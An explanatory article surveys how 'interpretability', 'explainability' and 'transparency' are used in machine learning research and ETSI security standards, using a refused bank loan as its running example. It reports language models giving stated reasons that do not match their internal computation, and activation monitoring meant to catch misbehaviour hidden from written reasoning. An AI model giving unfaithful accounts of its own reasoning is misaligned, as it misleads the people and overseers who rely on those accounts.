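# What interpretability, explainability and transparency mean in machine learning research, security practice and EU law

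## What can someone who asks for an explanation of an AI decision be asking for?

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Developers create these systems by running a learning procedure on past cases rather than writing the rules by hand. The result is a trained model, which is a large set of numbers with instructions for combining them to turn a new input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. People affected by these outputs, or responsible for them, want AI systems to be interpretable, explainable or transparent. All three words now appear in research papers, security standards and European law, but the people who use them often want different things.

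People ask for explanations partly because many trained models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot understand how they get from input to output. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a model's workings can be hidden from the observer, or visible but too complex to follow. A bank can fix the first problem by handing over its files, but not the second.

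### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a trained model scored the application too low. Four parties ask for "an explanation". The applicant wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the decision. The bank's security team wants to know whether the bank ran the approved version of the model, and whether anyone tampered with the model or its data. A regulator wants to know how the bank tested the model and whether it treats borrowers fairly. A researcher wants to know how the model works.

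Someone who asks for an explanation of an AI decision may want one or more of seven things: documentation of the system, a log of what happened, the inputs that mattered, the training data that mattered, the change that would have reversed the result, the model's own stated reasons, or the computation inside the model. Mittelstadt calls "explanation" a catch-all and notes that someone a system has classed as high risk might ask why, but might equally ask how the developer trained the model, on which data, and what justifies using it at all.

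The answers also differ in scope. A global explanation covers how the system behaves in general, for every applicant, while a local explanation covers one decision, such as this refusal. Even an excellent global explanation can fail to tell the applicant why they were refused, and even many local explanations may not show the regulator how the system behaves in general.

### Documentation and logs

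Documentation is a global explanation. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a car's user manual, since it covers what data went into the system, how well the system performs and where its limits lie. It can include data provenance, a record of where data came from, who is responsible for it and whether anyone altered it. Regulators and auditors can use this information, as can safety certifiers, who need to know how the developer verified and validated a system, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025). But documentation is the same for every applicant, so it cannot show why a particular applicant failed. It may also have gaps, since Beaudouin and colleagues would allow less detail where disclosure might expose trade secrets or help people manipulate the system.

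Someone who asks for an explanation may want the log entry for a single decision, which the system writes as it runs and which records the time, the model version, the input values and the resulting score. The security team needs this record, and often the regulator does too. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's fraud-detection system whose compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace, while its fraud analysts want to see which features of a payment triggered an alert. Similarly, in *HADA* (2025), a design for AI decision systems that uses a bank's loan decisions as its example, the customer gets reasons in ordinary language, and the audit manager gets read-only access to the decision path, the model version and the input values.

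A log cannot show why those values led to that score. A bank could keep a perfect log of a model that nobody understands. The bank still needs the log because, as Mittelstadt observes, nobody can compute an explanation afterwards if the system failed to record the necessary data.

### Inputs, training data and reversals

An applicant who asks "what counted against me?" is asking about inputs. The usual answer is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that indicate how much each part of the input contributed to one output. It might show that existing debts lowered the score a lot, a short time in the current job lowered it slightly, and income raised it.

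The reliability of those numbers depends on the model. Some simple models add up a weighted contribution from each input, so the contributions are part of the calculation itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that banks often favour such models because their staff find them easy to work with. Explaining a more complex model requires a separate method, applied afterwards, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods change the inputs, measure how the output changes, and fit a simpler model that imitates the complex one near the case in question. Beaudouin and colleagues describe this as an educated guess about what happens inside the black box, with no guarantee that it is right. The explanation can also vary from one run to the next. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example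 of SHAP, a popular method that picks out different "important" inputs for the same credit refusal when it is run twice with different random settings.

Simple models are safer in this respect, but a model labelled simple can still be hard to follow if, for example, it is a decision tree with thousands of branches. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that the model's maker still has to prove. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers at first took the weights as a readable account of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

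Feature attributions suit developers and analysts, who can use them to find errors or to decide whether to overrule the model. They are less useful to applicants, because a list of contributions does not show them what to do next. Martens and colleagues consider a raw SHAP chart sent to a layperson a bad explanation even when it is accurate.

A loan applicant may be asking how the model's training data, rather than their own inputs, influenced the decision. Those data are records of past borrowers. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular records influenced an output, so the answer would be a ranked list of old loans. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the underlying idea as a thought experiment about how the prediction would change if one example had been missing. The direct test is to delete the record, retrain the model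 and compare the predictions. Doing this for every record takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead. In neural networks, these estimates can differ from what retraining would show.

Developers can use these estimates to look for mislabelled records. Outsiders seldom can, because the work typically requires full access, which only the developer has. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) addresses this problem. Training-data attribution is also not a substitute for data provenance. A provenance record can establish that the bank bought a set of loan files from a particular supplier, but not whether those files affected this refusal. An influence estimate might rank one of the files highest without showing where it came from or whether the bank had any right to it.

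For most applicants, the useful answer is probably a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. "With lower debts, you would have got the loan" is short, and the applicant can understand it without knowing how the model works. A counterfactual helps most when the applicant can act on it. Górski contrasts becoming younger, which is impossible, with cancelling a credit card. A counterfactual that the applicant can't act on may still be useful. For example, if the model would have approved a woman's application had she been a man, she has evidence of discrimination.

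Counterfactuals can mislead because one decision usually has many of them, and the bank picks which to send. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that truthfully tells a woman it has refused about her income, her job tenure and the size of the loan, but withholds the fact that changing her gender alone would have reversed the result. A counterfactual also doesn't show how the model weighs its inputs in general, so the regulator learns little from one.

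### The model's own reasons

Unlike older credit models, language models can write out reasons for their own outputs. Such text is called a self-generated rationale. One kind is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. If a bank used a language model to assess a credit application, the rationale might be a clear paragraph about the applicant's unstable employment. Because anyone can read such a paragraph, the bank might be tempted to send it to everyone who asks for an explanation.

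An explanation of a refusal may have little to do with what produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg urge researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, which is whether a reader finds it convincing. A refusal letter that cites unstable employment is plausible but unfaithful if the model never used employment history. The two researchers suggest that such an explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on it, as a judge might with a prediction of reoffending. Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that the distinction matters especially for language models, because their fluent text can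 hide a failure.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open language models score real loan records and asked each model how a borrower's debt-to-income ratio affects repayment. All three answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely. But for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the measurements showed high ratios pushing its predictions towards repayment. Those measurements were post-hoc estimates, so the mismatch does not prove that the model's answer was wrong, but a bank could not safely put both explanations in the same file.

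A reader can sometimes catch a false explanation just by comparing it with the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and to name what a rejected profile lacked. In about a third of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact named as missing. In one of three sets of trials, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, suggesting that the stated reasons sometimes affected the choice. The other two sets did not confirm this.

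A bank might instead keep its ordinary credit model and have a language model write the refusal letters, which would then be one system's account of another. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They found that language models almost always kept the right factors when given a ranking computed from the credit model, but generally matched that ranking poorly when they had to work out the factors themselves. Such a letter can therefore be accurate only if the factors it is based on were identified correctly.

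### The computation inside

The researcher may instead want an explanation from mechanistic interpretability, which is research into the computations inside a neural network. For the loan question, that explanation would describe which internal parts responded to the application and how they combined to produce the score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these parts can be anything from single neurons to whole layers.

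This kind of work can detect an unfaithful rationale. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the rough sum of two numbers of about that size, while other parts calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup.

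An applicant could not use such a map. Mittelstadt points out more generally that a complete and correct explanation may help someone debugging a system but be useless to a person who wants to know which parts of their financial history led to their application being rejected. The map would not help the security team much either, because it contains no record of who changed what, or when.

### What the seven answers leave open

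Meeting the requests on the list would not establish that the refusal was right, which an applicant might reasonably expect an explanation to do. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict default well from proxies for its causes, so a perfect answer to the first question may not answer the second. Górski argues that consumers need a justification, meaning reasons that are acceptable under legal and social norms, and that technical explanations alone often fail to provide one. This is a claim about what the law should require, and a bank could meet every technical request on the list without giving such a justification.

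Different groups use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" for different items on this list. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for documentation and "interpretability" for the workings of the model, while Beaudouin and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms and place both within transparency. A bank that published the manual for its loan model could call the model transparent in Mittelstadt's sense without giving the applicant, the security team or the researcher what they had asked for.

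## How do machine learning researchers use the three words?

Machine learning researchers disagree about what the three words mean. Several of the definitions they still cite date from 2016 to 2018, and later authors have merged, altered or reversed them.

### DARPA's programme

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the wish for explanations to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which imitated specialists in fields such as medicine and geology. An expert system worked with symbols, so it could print the steps behind a conclusion. However, developers often found these steps hard to follow, and the specialists did not recognise their own reasoning in them.

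*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. The abbreviation became popular through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which launched a programme of that name in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted models that are easier to explain but still predict accurately, and tools that help users understand individual decisions, the system's strengths and weaknesses, and how it will behave in future. A loan officer with such a tool would know why the model rejected a particular applicant and for which kinds of borrower its predictions tend to be wrong.

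DARPA used "explainable" as the broad word, and building interpretable models was one of its three strategies for explainable AI. The other two were deep explanation and model induction. Model induction meant fitting a simpler model to a black box, as many post-hoc methods do.

One of the programme's own teams found that giving people an explanation does not guarantee that they understand. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked, and that these ideas were often hard to change.

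### Transparency without disclosure

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable but seldom said what they meant. Lipton concluded that the word covers several ideas and sorted them into two groups, transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from the model through text, pictures or similar past cases, even if its workings stay obscure.

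Lipton divides transparency into three forms, and credit scoring illustrates all three. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, such as the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments, and converts the total into a probability. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs in a reasonable time. A loan officer could do this for a logistic regression with five inputs but not for one with five thousand. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

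Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to make intuitive sense on its own. In a credit model, an input called "number of late payments" meets this requirement, but an anonymised input called "variable 212" does not. Lipton warns against trusting intuitive weights too far, because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the weight a credit model gives to a short time in the current job might change once the bank adds the applicant's age.

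Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new datasets. Lipton noted that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks. The guarantee would be useful to a bank that retrains its model every month, but not to an applicant the bank refused.

None of Lipton's three tests for transparency requires the bank to disclose anything. A secret scorecard with five inputs is transparent by these tests if someone who had it could follow it. Lipton also points out that human brains fail all three tests, although people readily explain their decisions. A human loan officer is therefore a black box who offers post-hoc explanations, which is a problem for anyone who calls human decisions interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable.

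Later authors kept Lipton's labels but changed the meaning of one. Lipton applied "algorithmic transparency" to training, whereas *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model produces its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies it to the path from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a training procedure that nobody understands could produce a short scorecard. A bank that tells its auditor the loan model is "algorithmically transparent" therefore has to say whose definition it is using.

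### Definitions that depend on a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as a system's ability to give a person an explanation, or some other presentation, "in understandable terms". This definition relies on the idea of explanation, and they acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They object that researchers had been judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", although the field already had more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years. They propose measuring how well explanations work.

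They propose three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** real people do the real task. Lawyers might look for discrimination in a bank's loan files, with and without the model's explanations. The researchers would also check how much explanations written by people help.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, so the subjects need not be experts. Someone might see an explanation and a loan application and try to predict the model's score, or say what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan.
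- **Functionally-grounded:** no people take part. The researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of branches in the credit model's decision tree. The number means little unless earlier experiments have shown that people understand smaller trees better.

These tests differ in what they measure. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tests, people choose the better of two explanations, which measures only plausibility. Asking people to predict the model's output is a stricter test, but an explanation that identifies the wrong inputs can still pass if those inputs correlate with the ones the model uses.

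Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also defines interpretability in relation to a person. Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and treats explainability as the same thing. Interpretability then comes in degrees and varies with the observer. A loan model could be highly interpretable to the statistician who built it and barely interpretable to the applicant. Unlike Doshi-Velez and Kim, who ask for understandable terms, Miller asks for an understanding of causes, so a clear list of factors that merely correlate with refusals would fall short of Miller's definition.

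Miller reserves "explanation" for one way of reaching that understanding, in which someone explicitly explains a decision to a person. Miller draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to argue that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A loan applicant might ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, why it refused this applicant but approved a neighbour, or why it refused now after approving last year. Each question needs a different answer, and a list of important inputs may not answer any of them.

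Miller also notes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it can have different goals. If a bank mainly wants an applicant's trust, a convincing explanation may serve it better than the true cause. Miller's definition doesn't justify this, because an applicant who believes a false cause has not understood the decision.

### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes the two words that Miller equates. For Rudin, an interpretable model usually has a form that the developer has constrained so that the model is useful to someone or is consistent with expert knowledge. For example, a developer might prevent a credit score from rising as late payments increase. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because different fields need different constraints.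 An explanation, by contrast, is usually a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour.

Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model perfectly, the bank could use it instead of the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody can tell whether a given applicant is among them. Even a second model that always gives the same score as the original might calculate it differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

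This argument works best against stand-in models. A statement about part of a calculation, such as that the model does not take the applicant's postcode as an input, can be true even though it is incomplete.

Rudin also uses "black box" more broadly than Lipton, to include models that people could understand if they weren't secret. The five-input scorecard that a bank keeps to itself is transparent by Lipton's definition but a black box by Rudin's.

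Black boxes do not always predict better than interpretable models, though developers often defend them by saying they do. DARPA's call for proposals included a graph of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but Rudin points out that it had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes was about as accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data.

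Most machine learning researchers have not followed Rudin. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that the case against explaining black boxes lost support as AI grew more capable, partly because inherently interpretable models often perform worse. They add that researchers who rejected Rudin's argument also stopped distinguishing between explanation and interpretation. Rudin's evidence may still hold for the loan model, since most of it comes from tables of meaningful facts, like a loan application. But language models work with free text, and nobody has a three-rule substitute for them.

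### The same pair, defined in opposite ways

Some authors still distinguish between the words, but in different ways. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) follows Rudin in saying that a decision tree is interpretable, while a black box with post-hoc explanations is only explainable. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses interpretability for understanding a trained model and explainability for justifying one prediction, which is close to the difference between global and local explanations. In *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), explainability means giving insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability is how well those insights make sense given what the audience knows. Under these definitions, a chart of feature attributions could make the loan model explainable even if the chart is uninterpretable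 to the applicant.

Two sources contradict each other on which word covers a model's inner workings. *Explain To Decide* (2023) says that interpretability answers "why?", by relating a model's inputs to its outputs, and that explainability answers "how?", by describing its internal procedures. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews with people from industry and universities. In 10 of them, "interpretability" meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. A map of the internal layers of a bank's credit model would therefore belong under explainability in *Explain To Decide* and under interpretability in those ten interviews. NIST, the American standards agency, agrees with *Explain To Decide* in putting the mechanism under explainability.

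The fifteen interviews show that people who work with these methods disagree about how to use the words, but they are too few to show how common each usage is in the field. The same study's literature review found that some authors treat the words as synonyms, while others distinguish them but do not agree on how they differ. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains how the two words differ and then states that it will use them interchangeably.

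### Interpretability as the study of network internals

In AI laboratories, "interpretability" now usually means research into what happens inside a neural network. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as "understanding the inner workings of AI systems". Even a clear refusal letter to an applicant would not count as interpretability in this sense.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace much of this usage to the label "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah coined and first used publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. At the time, machine learning mostly meant image recognition, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution that highlights the pixels that matter to a classification. Other researchers were growing sceptical of these maps, and Olah wanted a name to distinguish the study of a network's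 internal circuits from them. Several of the researchers later moved to Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues compared their work in 2021 to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

The researchers also turned from images to language models. Specialists in natural language processing had been studying the insides of these models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the field and worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums that many established researchers did not read. The established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

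Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical sense covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, and the broad technical sense covers any description of the network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the newer community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

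Suppose a researcher switches off one internal component of a neural loan model and finds that this component turned high debts into a low score. That work is mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense. If the researcher finds only that a component is active whenever debts are high, the finding is a correlation and fits only the broad technical sense. A chart of how each input affects the score does not describe the model's internals, but it could still count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense, depending on who made it.

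Saphra and Wiegreffe give evidence that researchers do use "mechanistic" in the cultural senses. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, gave no strict definition of the field and said that it "feels distinct". The community has also returned to a form of saliency, which Olah had wanted to set the work apart from. Established researchers, meanwhile, began to call their own work mechanistic as students and funders took an interest in the label.

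Some authors have since tried to restore a strict meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires, among other things, that an explanation be falsifiable and trace the causal process from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that requiring a complete path from input to output would exclude most of the field's early work. It would exclude the discovery of induction heads, for instance, because they are only one part of the path to the prediction. These components help a language model continue a repeated pattern, such as ABAB, by looking back to what followed the same letter earlier. The looser usage has also persisted. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although the technique, which tests what information a network's internal states contain, is older than the label.

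Meanwhile, the laboratories have become less committed to finding complete mechanisms. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

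Lindsey says that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. The team therefore wants to monitor the models' activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it handles an input. It also investigates why models have misbehaved in particular incidents. Anthropic says the team's methods include natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text.

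"Interpretability" at Anthropic still refers to the inside of the network, but it no longer implies a full account of the mechanism. If a bank monitored a neural credit model in this way, it might learn that the model was detecting applicants' nationality without learning how the model calculated the score. Translating activations into text also blurs Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation, because the material comes from inside the model, as transparency would require, but Lipton counts explanations in words as post-hoc.

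### Separate communities

Preece and colleagues suggest that the terms vary because different communities want different things. Developers want to test and debug their systems, and use both "explainability" and "interpretability". Theorists want to understand neural networks and prefer "interpretability". Ethicists, among whom Preece and colleagues count lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance of fairness and accountability, and also use "intelligibility" and "legibility". Users want to know whether to act on an output, but they write little of the literature.

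The paper connects this to the distinction in software engineering between verification, which means checking whether the developer built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether it is the right system to build. Developers and theorists tend to focus on verification, so they want to see the credit model's workings. Users and ethicists tend to focus on validation, so the loan officer and the regulator may learn more from post-hoc explanations, such as comparisons with similar past applicants.

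Preece and colleagues admit that they risk overgeneralising, and they do not count who uses which word. Their account fits the laboratories well, since the theorists' word, "interpretability", became the name of a research field there. It explains less about the surveys that contradict each other, because the people who wrote them belong to much the same community. It also cannot explain why two groups that both studied the insides of language models needed separate labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation of that split, that the groups published in different places and did not read each other's work, is more convincing.

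### Whether researchers need the concept

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2019), arguing that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan thinks they should pursue those goals directly, because focusing on interpretability leads them to overlook other solutions. A regulator who suspects that the loan model is biased against women could compare refusals and defaults for men and women with similar finances, without understanding how the model works.

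Doshi-Velez and Kim had already conceded part of this. They accept that nobody needs explanations from a system that sorts post by postal code, and that researchers have made progress on fairness and privacy by defining them formally, without needing interpretability. But they argue that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A bank can test for every form of discrimination it has thought of, and the model may still discriminate in a way the bank did not consider.

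Lipton recounts a case that supports the reply. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the danger, because the pattern made its predictions more accurate. To find the problem, someone had to look at what the model had learned about asthma. Krishnan's advice is sound when a bank or regulator can say exactly what it is checking for, but it offers less protection against faults that nobody has thought to test for.

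## What do security standards and security teams mean by them?

When security teams ask for an AI system to be explainable or transparent, they usually want records that show what the system did, whether anyone tampered with it and who has to fix it when it fails. ETSI, a standards body that began in telecommunications, has published a European standard entirely about these two properties, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). It sets out how designers and implementers can assure other people that an AI system's processing is explicable and transparent. It updates ETSI's 2023 report of the same title, which only gave advice.

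### ETSI's definitions

ETSI prefers the word "explicability" because it considers "explainability" uncommon in UK English. It calls the two words interchangeable but defines them differently. Explicability is the "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood". Explainability, as defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 and adopted by ETSI, is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This difference is new, since the 2023 report defined explicability the same way but had no separate definition of explainability.

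This difference matters to the refused loan applicant. A bank can account for the refusal by showing that the approved version of its model scored the application at a certain time, using certain data. That seems enough for explicability, which requires only that someone can account for the action or understand it. For explainability, the bank would have to name the important factors, such as the applicant's debts. ETSI's detailed requirements for explicability mostly concern records, although its summary of the term, "show your working", sounds like a request for the calculation.

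ETSI defines transparency as the "property of an action to be open to inspection with no hidden properties". Even a secret scorecard, by contrast, can be transparent by Lipton's tests. ETSI's wording is stricter than its intention. It adds in a note that the requirement should not affect mechanisms that protect intellectual property, so a bank could apparently keep parts of its model secret and still call the system transparent.

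ETSI points out that "transparent" has nearly the opposite meaning elsewhere in computing, where it can describe a process that works without the user noticing it. A bank's engineer might call a new fraud check transparent to loan officers, meaning that they won't notice it. A regulator might take this to mean that the officers can examine it.

ETSI describes the relationship between transparency and explicability in two ways, without settling on one. It describes explicability as one element of achieving transparency, and its template for a transparency statement incorporates the explicability statements. Elsewhere it calls transparency a prerequisite for explicability.

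### Documents for a lay reader

ETSI uses "static explicability" for documentation that gives a lay person a reasonable understanding of the system's main data flows and processing steps. Developers must document four things:

- the purpose of the system and the role of AI in achieving it
- where the data come from, and how the developer verifies that each source is authentic
- what each data source is for
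- who is liable for correcting errors in each part of the system

ETSI strongly recommends, but does not require, that developers explain how they checked the quality of the data, including any bias. It notes that model cards, short documents about a model's performance and intended use, already provide much of this information.

The standard's example is a garden camera that recognises cats, dogs, foxes and badgers. A lay person can understand what the camera is for and where its training pictures came from, and can test it by walking a dog past it. A loan applicant cannot test a refusal this way, because nobody can see whether the applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank never made.

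ETSI expects this documentation to reveal some kinds of bias. It gives the example of an AI system that filters job candidates by a personal characteristic instead of by merit, and argues that its requirements would expose the filter. They probably would if the developer had chosen the filter deliberately and described it honestly. But a loan model can learn to give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes without anyone intending it, and a developer who doesn't know about the pattern can't document it.

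### Evidence from the running system

Run-time explicability is a service that, while the system runs, collects and keeps "irrefutable evidence" about the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it, so that someone can later judge whether the action was valid at the time. ETSI intends this service for the developer and others in the supply chain, but writes the static requirements with a lay reader in mind.

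ETSI acknowledges that run-time explicability closely resembles non-repudiation, a security property that prevents a party from denying something it did. For example, a customer who digitally signed a payment order cannot plausibly deny sending it. ETSI wants the same assurance that an AI component took part in an action or received another component's output. It avoids the term "non-repudiation" because non-repudiation is for settling disputes, while run-time explicability is for explaining actions. In practice, though, explaining an action here mostly means establishing which components and data were involved.

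ETSI requires the developer to state which events the system logs. Each log entry must contain enough to identify what triggered the event, and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware, and the data and its supply chain. ETSI does not ask for a detailed record of every decision, because producing one might overload a fast system. It says the goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but none of the fields it recommends contains a rationale. The developer also chooses which events to log, so a bank could apparently comply without logging ordinary refusals.

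Even "why" has a special meaning in the standard. An annex applies six questions (what, why, when, how, where and who) to every asset in the system and every attempt to access one. The "why" questions are why the asset is in the system and why someone is accessing it. For the loan model, the answers would establish that the model belongs in the bank's system and that the application software had a reason to call it, but they would not explain why the loan was refused.

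Designers must also publish how accurate they expect the system to be. ETSI recommends two measures, precision and recall. Suppose a bank tests its model on 120 old loans that defaulted and many that didn't. The model flags 80 loans as likely to default, and 50 of those did. Precision is the share of flagged loans that defaulted, which is 50/80, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of defaulted loans that the model flagged, which is 50/120, or about 42%. Anyone deciding how far to trust the model needs these figures, but they describe its performance across many borrowers and can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

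### Data that nobody has altered

The third part of the standard, data transparency, covers where data come from and whether anyone has changed them. The usual tool for detecting changes is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If someone alters even one digit of a borrower's income, the code will almost certainly change. A supplier can send the bank a file of old loans along with its hash. The bank then recalculates the hash from the file it received, and if the two hashes differ, the file is not the one the supplier sent.

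ETSI requires assurance of data integrity in transit and in storage. A hash is less useful during processing, which usually changes the data. At that stage, ETSI asks for assurance that the processing itself is sound.

The main text also requires the recipient to identify the source, verify who is liable for it, or verify that it has authority to share the data. Any one of these is enough, but the template at the end of the standard has a space for all three. A bank could satisfy the main text by identifying its supplier, without checking whether the supplier had authority to share the loan records, but it would have to leave part of the template blank.

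These checks can show that the bank received what the supplier sent, but not that the supplier sent a fair sample. A supplier could send only authentic records but leave out most of the borrowers in one district who repaid. Every hash would match, and the model would still rate people in that district as bad risks. ETSI recognises a similar limit in an annex on data quality. Looking for unusual values is one way to detect poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, but ETSI warns that this may not always be practical. For example, someone can influence opinion on social media by changing the emphasis of data without altering the data much. A filter for unusual values may also remove genuine variation.

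### The refused loan under ETSI's standard

Suppose the bank meets all of these requirements. Its file on the refused applicant might contain the following:

| Part of the standard | What the bank could put in the file |
|---|---|
| Static explicability | A plain statement that AI estimates the risk of default; a list of data suppliers and what their data are for; the name of the department liable for errors |
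| Run-time explicability | A log entry with the time, the model version, the server and the application data; the model's expected precision and recall |
| Data transparency | Matching hashes for the application and the training data; the verified identity of each data supplier |

With this file, the security team could check whether someone had swapped the model or edited the application, and the bank would know who has to correct an error. The applicant would still not know whether debts, income or a short time in the job led to the refusal. The bank could not find this in the file either, but it could use the logged data to compute a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation afterwards.

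ETSI's 23-page document covers XAI methods, which might give the applicant an answer, in one short subsection. It describes them as academic research that complements its own approach, and it does not require developers to use any of them. It names a few, including layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method for neural networks that it mentions for image recognition.

The subsection does mention using XAI to find spurious patterns that a model has learned from its training data and that lead to wrong decisions. This use should interest a security team. Logs and hashes would not reveal the fault, because authentic, unaltered loan records can contain misleading patterns.

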